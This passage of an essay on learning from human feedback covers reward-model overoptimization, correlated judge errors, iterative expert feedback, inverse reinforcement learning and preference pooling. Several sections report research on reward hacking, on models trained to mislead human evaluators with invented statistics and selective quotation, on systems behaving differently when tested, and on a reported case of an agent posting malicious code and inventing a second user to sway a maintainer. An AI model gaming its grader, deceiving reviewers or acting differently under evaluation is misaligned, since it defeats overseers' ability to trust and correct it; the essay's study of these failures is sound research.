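so raising an output's score means making the learner more likely to write it. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons cannot add any information about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under idealised conditions the two routes lead to the same policy. One of the conditions is that the policy and the reward model can express equivalent sets of preferences.

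In practice the two routes led to different results when Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser for both. On the reward-model route, the learner wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones became a new training pair. When GPT-4o judged the results, this route led by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the lead was about the same when they used only a fraction of the comparisons.

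Their explanation is that a good reward is simpler than a good policy, and networks need fewer examples to learn simpler rules. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward. In a maze, for example, the reward only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas the policy must specify the right direction at every junction.

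They tried to rule out other explanations. For example, nearly tripling the number of generated training pairs hardly helped, so the advantage did not come from the volume of data. They also predicted that it should vanish wherever judging is no simpler than writing, and found this in two cases:

- **Two-word summaries.** Writing one requires almost no planning. The reward-model route gained about 1 percentage point at most.
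- **Summaries graded by ROUGE-L.** This version of ROUGE counts the words that match a reference summary in the same order. A model that can grade this way must in effect know the reference, and could simply write it out. The reward-model route gained nothing.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. The formula that DPO uses also turns a language model into a judge, and such judges often do worse than separate reward models. Razin and colleagues prove that these judges don't have to learn the harder task of writing good answers, which would have been a natural explanation for the gap. With β = 1, a model can score every right answer 3 points above every wrong one while its chance of producing a right answer rises by a factor of at most about 20, for example from one in a billion to one in 50 million.

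Razin and colleagues confirmed this with the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. The DPO-style judge told right routes from wrong ones 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for the separate reward model, yet it never produced a right route. The researchers instead attribute the usual weakness of such judges to their reliance on exact wording. DPO-style judges did worse than separate reward models when the answers were paraphrased or translated, but as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

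This could also explain why the reward-model route lost its advantage in two cases. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L rewards exact wording. So the advantage on ordinary summaries is better established than the reason for it. A proof by Shi and colleagues supports the simplicity argument, but *DDO-RM* (2026), which builds on it, cautions that the proof covers only particular kinds of reward and policy.

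There is also evidence that learning to judge solutions directly improves the ability to produce them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge whether their own solutions were correct became about as good at solving the problems as models trained to solve them. For one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, training on judging gave better results on all six benchmarks.

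### Tasks that people cannot judge

The approach fails if the judge cannot tell good work from bad. Sometimes this is because the judge lacks the necessary material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), language-model judges reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587 without the source document (guessing gives 0.5) and at least 0.775 with it. Using a more capable judge did not make up for the missing document. Similarly, an editor who skips the article would grade a summary on how well it reads rather than whether it is true, and search would then produce well-written summaries that might be false.

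For other tasks, no document would help. A reader without medical training cannot tell which of two treatment plans is better, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2040. Stiennon and colleagues considered their method suitable for any task where people can compare outputs, and suggested that later work study tasks people can't easily evaluate.

A person who can judge single outputs may also be unable to write down the standard she applies. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that language models have trouble listing every acceptable answer to a question, because listing the answers requires producing them. The editor may likewise recognise a good summary that her own rubric would reject. If the newspaper selects drafts by rubric alone, it can lose the benefit of her being better at judging than at writing.

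### Judges that share the learner's blind spots

A judge may also make the same mistakes as the learner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the strongest model from each of several groups to grade other models' answers. The judges consistently overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted a wrong answer whenever they would have given the same one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of the same effect in medicine when the judge and the learner come from the same model family and share the same gaps in knowledge.

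Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on questions that 100 people had each answered. The models made mistakes on the same questions so often that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the loss.

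The best-of-16 example shows how much shared errors reduce the gain. If nine proxies each had a correlation of 0.6 with quality and made independent errors, their average would have a correlation of 0.91, and the chosen summary would be 1.61 standard deviations better than a typical one. With two effective votes, the correlation is 0.73 and the gain is 1.29 standard deviations. Adding a different type of judge may not make the errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for making decisions, and found that both made many of the same errors.

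When the judge and the learner make the same error, choosing the highest-scoring draft makes that error more common. Suppose the writing system gives a minister the wrong title in half its drafts, and the proxy, which has learned the same wrong title, scores those drafts one standard deviation higher. If the proxy chooses each summary from 16 drafts, about 87 per cent of the chosen summaries will contain the mistake. If the editor checked random drafts, she would see the mistake only half the time and underestimate how often it reaches readers, so she should check the summaries that the proxy has chosen.

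## When the learner exploits the proxy's errors, and what fresh human feedback repairs

Moderate search improves the newspaper's summaries, but further search can undo the improvement. This is overoptimization, and it has two causes. Search favours outputs that the proxy overrates, such as the drafts that gave the minister the wrong title. Training also changes the system's summaries until they no longer resemble those the editor graded, so the proxy's scores are based on little evidence.

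### Why a good proxy stops working

Overrating alone need not make the summaries worse. Suppose the proxy's score is the editor's grade plus random noise unrelated to the grade, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected grade then keeps rising with the score:

expected rise in grade = rise in score × Var(grade) / (Var(grade) + Var(noise)).

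If the noise varies as much as the grades, a summary that scores 10 points above average is only 5 points better on average. The newspaper gains less than the proxy's score suggests, but more search still helps. The calculation for the best of 16 drafts relied on this assumption.

For the grades to fall, the relation between score and grade has to change as the search goes on. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. In a newspaper version with invented scores, the system writes three kinds of summary:

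| Kind | Share at the start | Editor would publish | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 49% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Dull | 49% | 60% | 0.44 |
| Sensational | 2% | 40% | 0.64 |

Across the summaries the system writes at the start, the score has a correlation of 0.88 with the editor's chance of publishing, so the proxy looks excellent. Now the newspaper trains the system to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence. The best policy multiplies each summary's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β allows more optimization:

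| β | Sensational summaries | Average proxy score | Editor would publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.532 | 74% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.617 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 78% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 55% |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 40% |

At first, training replaces dull summaries with clear ones. Once the dull ones are gone, the learner can raise its score only by writing sensational ones. Only about four of her 200 grades would be for sensational summaries. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies.

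An imperfect proxy doesn't always make performance rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues that also found conditions under which performance improves steadily, declines immediately, or declines and then improves. The outcome depends on whether the proxy overrates the outputs that search can reach.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues needed far more ground-truth judgments than people could supply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained and tested proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model. Then they optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

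With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best of n drafts: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast the score improves at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

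The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For the best of n drafts, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d, and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

The KL divergence for the best of n drafts is log n − (n − 1)/n. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, and measure the gain in standard deviations of the gold score:

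| Drafts | d | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With these values, 16 drafts bring nine-tenths of the possible gain, and it would take an impractically large number of drafts for the gain to fall to zero. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 and falls to zero when it reaches 148.

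Gao and colleagues chose the formula for drafts using results with up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in β have a large effect because the peak depends on β exponentially. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

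More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while four times as many comparisons helped a lot. The editor's 200 would have been too few to train such a proxy, though a general judge adjusted with a few labels needs fewer. The learner's size mattered less than one might expect. A learner with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

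*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. In its experiments, correcting for length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the problem in reinforcement learning, DPO and choosing among finished outputs.

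### Experiments from 2026

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared language models as judges of story writing. The gold model, which again stood in for the human, had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. Some of the smaller judges reasoned in writing before each verdict, and others answered directly. At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered directly trained better writers. At the peak, the writers they trained led by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. Between the peak and the end of training, those writers lost 60 points on average, while the writers trained by reasoning judges lost 130.

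The same mismatch appeared within a single judge's training. A version that was right 79.2 per cent of the time trained a better writer than a later version that was right 82.3 per cent of the time. So the newspaper could choose the wrong proxy if it picked the one that scored best on summaries the editor had already judged. A larger judge was a safer choice, and the gains from size continued even when the judge was several times the size of the writer.

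Readers may not agree with these rankings. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from a highly rated writer began with the same line, a repetition that a judge comparing two stories at a time can easily miss. The gold model also answered directly, so it may have had similar preferences to the winning judges. Another model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from a writer trained by direct-answer judges in only 42.

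Some learners get worse almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning on a proxy reward. The model's accuracy on 84 test questions was 50 per cent after 15 steps, 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45, while the proxy reward rose. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points. The answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

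Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used school arithmetic, where the right answers are known. The judges saw each problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer. These are the results for a learner with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 steps:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
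| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

This small learner's accuracy stayed at 32 per cent even when it trained on the correct answers, so the judges' labels don't explain its lack of progress, though they can explain its decline. A learner three times as large gained about 5 percentage points from correct labels and no more than 4 from any judge's labels.

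The wrong answers looked competent. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and every step was right except the last, which gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less often by the end. Wang could not determine whether a judge's ability matters more than its lead over the learner.

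### Stopping to ask the expert again

If training leads the learner to produce outputs that the proxy has had no graded examples of, the natural fix is to have an expert grade some of them. Ye and Benton tested this on the two tasks mentioned earlier. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read research proposals and planned the best first experiment for each. Claude Opus, a stronger model, played the expert in both, writing a detailed critique and then giving a score out of 100. The proxy began as a copy of the learner, given the expert's grading instructions.

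Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Methods that relied less on the expert had to match these gains. Longer training made the outputs collapse into a narrow pattern, so Ye and Benton stopped it manually.

An uncorrected proxy recovered 8 per cent of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39 per cent for plans (about 7 points). The expert checked the learner every 50 to 100 steps, and both figures come from the last check before the learner's scores fell, so they already include the benefit of early stopping.

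The first family of repairs changed only the proxy's prompt:

1. The expert assesses some of the learner's latest outputs.
2. The model that plays the expert compares ten of these assessments with the proxy's own and writes a rubric that should bring the proxy closer. It does this 10 or 20 times.
3. The three rubrics that agree best with the expert on other outputs become the new proxy, which averages their scores.
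4. The learner trains for 50 steps, and the expert grades 100 new outputs. If the grades have fallen clearly, the cycle restarts. Otherwise training continues.

The rubrics recovered up to 35 per cent of the gap for stories, with about a fiftieth of the expert assessments that direct training used. For plans they recovered about 35 per cent with a thirtieth of the assessments, but this result was no better than the uncorrected proxy's. Almost all the improvement came in the first round. Putting examples of the expert's grading in the prompt usually did worse, although separate examples for each story topic also recovered about 35 per cent.

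Writing a rubric took only ten assessments, but choosing among the rubrics took 800 graded outputs for stories and 960 for plans. An editor's 200 grades would not cover the first round.

To choose a rubric, Ye and Benton measured how closely the proxy's scores rise and fall with the expert's among outputs for the same prompt. The reason is mathematical. After one small step of training, the change in the expert's average grade is roughly proportional to

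average of [expert's grade × (proxy's score − proxy's average score for that prompt)].

The estimate is positive whenever the two sets of scores rise and fall together. In practice, it mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's grades were falling. One possible reason is that faults such as incoherence or excessive length can make grades collapse suddenly.

They also tested two rules for choosing more useful outputs for the expert to assess. One picked the outputs on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most, and the other picked those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither produced a better proxy than random choice. Two rubrics written from the same outputs differed more than the selection rules did. The test covered only prompted proxies, which can take in five to ten assessments at a time, so it does not rule out a benefit for fine-tuned ones.

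### Fine-tuning on the expert's comments

The second family of repairs fine-tuned the proxy to write the expert's whole assessment, including the comments and score. The smallest run for stories began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 every 500 steps. The largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps.

| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected proxy | 8% | 39% |
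| Rubrics | up to 35%, with 1/50 of the assessments | about 35%, with 1/30 |
| Fine-tuning, smaller runs | about 80%, with as few as 1/20 | 100%, with 1/10 |
| Fine-tuning, largest run | 100%, with 1/3 | 100% |

Fine-tuning the story proxy on a small number of assessments made it agree less with the expert than it had before, so even the smallest run started with thousands.

The learner soon overoptimized against the proxy trained on scores alone. Each batch of fresh scores sharply raised the proxy's agreement with the expert on the learner's current stories, but the agreement fell sharply again after a few hundred more steps of training. The proxy had apparently learned from the scores which of the current stories were better, but not the reasons, which it needed when the stories changed.

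The most direct evidence that fresh feedback repairs the proxy comes from an experiment in which Ye and Benton restarted the story writer and trained it each time against a single round's proxy. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which was trained only on the untrained learner's stories, did not. All three matched the expert's assessments of early stories about equally well, and the difference appeared only after several hundred steps. The later proxies were also trained on more assessments in total, so part of their advantage may come from the additional data.

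The exact savings are uncertain because each method was run only once or twice and the expert was an AI. A person in that role would have to write thousands of critiques and may become less careful as they tire.

### How many rounds are worth paying for

The 2022 formula predicts what repeated feedback should achieve. Divide the distance d into k rounds, each with a refitted proxy. One round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

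d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra gain is βd log k. In the earlier example, one round left no gain at a KL divergence of 148. Two rounds would gain 3.4 and four would gain 6.8. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The gain it predicts grows without limit as k rises, so the formula must fail when k is large enough.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a simulated human. After one round, the true score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. With further rounds, the score stayed above that level. But for most methods, improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

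Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones. But the learner did best when it went back to its starting point for each new proxy. Learners that continued from an overoptimized policy often failed to recover, even with a better proxy. Ye and Benton also found overoptimization hard to reverse, so they checked for it frequently. If the newspaper finds that its system has learned to write sensational summaries, it should probably return to an earlier version before training on the corrected proxy.

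### Remedies that use fewer new labels

A KL penalty keeps the learner near the outputs used to fit the proxy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty did no more than stopping training at the right moment would have. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues varied the equivalent setting in DPO from 0.1 to 0.002, and the weakest penalty gave the highest gold scores. Their learners may have stopped training before reaching the decline in gold score that a stronger penalty would have prevented.

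A small KL divergence is not always safe either. The legal model had already lost accuracy when its logged divergence was below 0.01. Gao and colleagues point out that a small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour a lot.

Early stopping needs true grades, because the proxy's score keeps rising after the true grades peak. At ten minutes each, the 100 grades that Ye and Benton used for a check would take the editor about 17 hours, and she could make at most two checks. If her grades have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two such checks has a standard error of 1.4 points. The uncorrected proxy's total gain on stories was only about 3 points, so she could easily miss the peak.

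Ensembles combine several proxies, in the hope that when one scores an output too highly, the others will not. Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of proxies from successive rounds. With proxies of 70 million parameters, this was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, both the average and the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling all the labels. Taking the lowest score is more cautious, since a summary needs a high score from every proxy, but it fails when they all overrate the same thing.

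Two other approaches try to account for the proxy's limits during training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the learned reward as uncertain and optimises for a range of possible rewards instead of one. This protects the learner only if the range includes something close to the editor's real standard. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the learner's internal activations to the reward model as training proceeds. Overoptimised responses had clearly different activations from normal ones, so monitoring activations could help detect overoptimisation between human checks.

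### When the human is fooled too

All these remedies assume that the editor grades correctly when asked. Let T be the grade she would give with unlimited time and every relevant fact. The proxy's error is then

Ĥ − T = (Ĥ − H) + (H − T).

Fresh labels reduce the first term, the gap between the proxy and the editor, but they cannot reduce the second, the editor's own error. Once the proxy copies her perfectly, the learner can exploit only the errors she makes herself.

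In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with real people. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on ordinary proxies for human judgement. One proxy was trained on people's choices between chatbot answers, and another on judgements of similar arguments about passages. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because people mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

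| Task and proxy | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, but the trained models became better at defending wrong answers, using invented statistics, selective quotation and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

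Labels collected at this point would make matters worse, because these evaluators would mark 65 or 70 of every 100 wrong answers about passages as right, and a new proxy would learn from those labels. Training the models on true correctness instead made them more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The fault was therefore in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe that had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

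The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, and the evaluators had little time. Wang's results show the same pattern with newer AI judges, but they do not measure how often current models fool people. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that the problem extends to science, because a convincing appearance is evidence of truth only while the two are correlated, and training for plausibility weakens that correlation. It includes no new test on human judges.

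For the newspaper, the remedy is to make the editor's grades more accurate before collecting more of them. Instead of spending ten minutes on each of 200 summaries, she could spend an hour on each of 30, checking every claim against the article and its sources. Thirty careful grades are too few to train a proxy, but they could show whether her quick grades are still as reliable as they used to be.

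Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding if models became able to manipulate the proxy on purpose, which the models of 2022 could not do. In November 2026 Christiano, who had proposed learned evaluators a decade earlier, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The concern, Field explains, is that training rewards models for a high score rather than for real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was acceptable. The case shows an AI system manipulating a human reviewer, but it does not show that training on human approval taught it to do so.

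Paul Christiano said that systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust to what the evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Fresh labels would then describe only how the system behaves when it expects to be graded. In an interview, he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gave no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

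## What this means for learning human values

Haste is not the only cause of the editor's own errors. Even with unlimited time, she might favour a writer she likes and wish she didn't. Let V be the grade that would match what she values. The proxy's distance from V splits into two parts, as its distance from her unhurried grade did:

Ĥ − V = (Ĥ − H) + (H − V).

Again, more labels shrink only the first part. Suppose she marks summaries about her home town 6 points too high, and her grades also vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of 25 such grades has a standard error of 2 points, and the average of 2,500 has a standard error of 0.2 points. The extra labels bring the proxy closer to a figure that is 6 points too high. A learner sometimes filters out a proxy's quirks, but a bonus for one town is easy to learn. If the learner did drop the bonus, the grades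 would not show whether it had corrected a mistake or overridden a real wish for more local news.

### Telling values from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. It has to assume something about how well the person pursues that reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) represents this with a planner, a rule p that turns a reward R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

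Suppose the editor writes accurate headlines when she has time and sensational ones at deadline. At least five explanations fit:

| What she values | How she chooses | Machine's headline with time | Machine's headline at deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Well, except under pressure | Accurate | Accurate |
| Sensation | Well, except when she has time to worry | Sensational | Sensational |
| Whatever she does | Perfectly | Accurate | Sensational |
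| The opposite of what she does | As badly as possible | Sensational | Accurate |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Either | Either |

The last two columns show what a machine would write if it accepted each explanation and served those values well. All five explanations will always predict the same choices, so watching her for longer can't show which is right. Her answer to a question is also behaviour, so asking her settles it only if the observer assumes that she is honest and knows her own values.

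Mindermann and Armstrong show that we cannot identify the right explanation here by taking the simplest one that fits, as scientists often do. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running the planner on the reward always reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The explanations in the last three rows of the table add almost nothing to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The first row also has to specify how much pressure causes which mistakes. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds little length either, so we cannot use simplicity even to distinguish her values from their exact opposite.

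A machine that doesn't know the reward can fall far short of the best possible behavior. Whatever it does, there is some reward for which its shortfall is at least half the greatest possible.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the absurd explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but only conjecture that the sensible one is more complex. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what counts as rational. The sign reversal does not depend on this conjecture. They also point out that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, and they infer from this that people share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They hope that, with a few such assumptions, the rest could be determined from data.

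In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano sets aside practical obstacles by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete list of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants wide open even then. A machine could use the list to imitate the person exactly, but to do better than the person it needs a model of their mistakes, which determines what to keep and what to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he writes. Training cannot supply that model by the usual test of how accurately a model predicts behaviour, because all five rows of the table pass it.

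Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people act roughly rationally and a simple account of their errors is about right. Driving from one place to another may qualify, but he doubts that designing a city does. Checking quotations is probably like driving, while deciding what the newspaper should cover is closer to designing a city.

### How accurate the assumptions must be

The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but not always. The Bradley–Terry formula applies this assumption to choices between two options. Noisy rationality tolerates more error than the assumption that people always choose the best option, which tolerates none according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

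Systematic mistakes cause more trouble than noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared different kinds of simulated irrationality and found that they sometimes made a person's reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks towards a nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead to consider. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

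Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give the more hopeful reply. They first prove that a tiny error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, ruin the inferred reward. But that proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a further condition, they show that

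average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model of it.

The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that someone who already prefers an option never stops preferring it because it became more rewarding. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. When the condition holds, a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

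That limit can still be very loose. Suppose a person has five possible actions, gets a reward of at most 1 per step, and values each later step at 0.98 times the one before, while the observer assumes 0.99. The paper's formula then allows a KL divergence of up to 500, which rules out almost nothing. In the experiments, however, the results were better. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and many misjudged gravity and crashed. The closer the assumed model was to how these people played, the more accurate the inferred reward was. But the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

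Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way this work measures error. Two rewards can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders, for example if one gives tiny positive numbers where the other gives tiny negative ones. They instead use a measure from 0 to 1 that is 0 only when two rewards rank all policies identically. By this measure, even the smallest error about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, which they describe as very large.

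An example helps explain the discounting result. Suppose an observer assumes that the editor values a point next week at 0.90 of a point today. Under that assumption, she is indifferent to giving up 9 points now to get 10 next week, and to giving up 9,000 to get 10,000. Such trades then never affect her choices, so the observer cannot tell from her choices whether her values include them. If her true rate is 0.91, the first trade gains her 0.1 points and the second gains her 100, which might outweigh everything else she cares about.

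Misjudging how noisy a person's choices are does no such harm, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward, but say ruling some out in advance might avoid the worst results. The Lunar Lander experiment ruled some out by leaving only one number unknown, so I think the two papers conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Modest assumptions can be enough when the observer already knows what kind of thing the person wants, as in Christiano's narrow tasks. Neither paper shows that they are enough for human values in general.

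### What pooling does when people disagree

So far there has been one editor. Suppose instead that ten editors compare three styles of summary. Six of them rank A over B over C, and four rank B over C over A. The table shows how often each style wins:

| Style | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

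Most editors prefer A to either alternative, but a reward model fitted to their pooled choices gives B the highest score. It predicts that 58 per cent of editors will choose B over A, when only 40 per cent do. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, in general, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry method ranks options by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

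*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that adding similar options can change the winner of a Borda count. In this example, C acts as a weaker copy of B because every editor ranks it just below B. Without C, A beats B by 60 per cent to 40. A writing system that produced many near-copies of one style could therefore tip the pooled score towards the best of them.

The rule can also reward dishonesty. If the six editors claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A, their first choice, would win.

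B may still be the right answer, because the six may find A only slightly better than B while the four find A unreadable. Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, which can hurt a minority as easily as protect one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If, to use invented figures, 80 per cent of users lose 1 point from hearing about the grant and 20 per cent gain 20, mentioning it is worth 3.2 points on average but loses four comparisons in five. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always show which option has the higher average value. Numerical grades could show this if a point meant the same to everyone.

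In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how far this can reduce average value. In their model, each person values every option between 0 and 1 and chooses noisily. Suppose a person who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time. If each person makes a single comparison, every training method has some population for which it achieves only about 40 per cent of the best possible average value. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival beats in direct comparisons, comes close to this limit. It would choose A in the example. The worst case for ordinary reward modelling is at least about twice as bad when choices are nearly free of noise, and it can become far worse when the learner also has to stay close to its starting policy. Real populations may lose much less than these worst cases.

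Other repairs keep the scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work showing that a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can restore agreement with the majority. But it also cites a result that, as more people give labels, majority preferences become almost certain to form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which no set of scores can represent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest detecting the disagreement first. Their reward model outputs a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They trained it on HH-RLHF, where half of the labels reward helpfulness and half harmlessness, without indicating which were which. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time. Using the low end of each answer's range reduced this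 to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The method shows where labels conflict but does not determine whose view should prevail. It might also help with a single editor whose standards change under deadline pressure.

### Whose labels to buy

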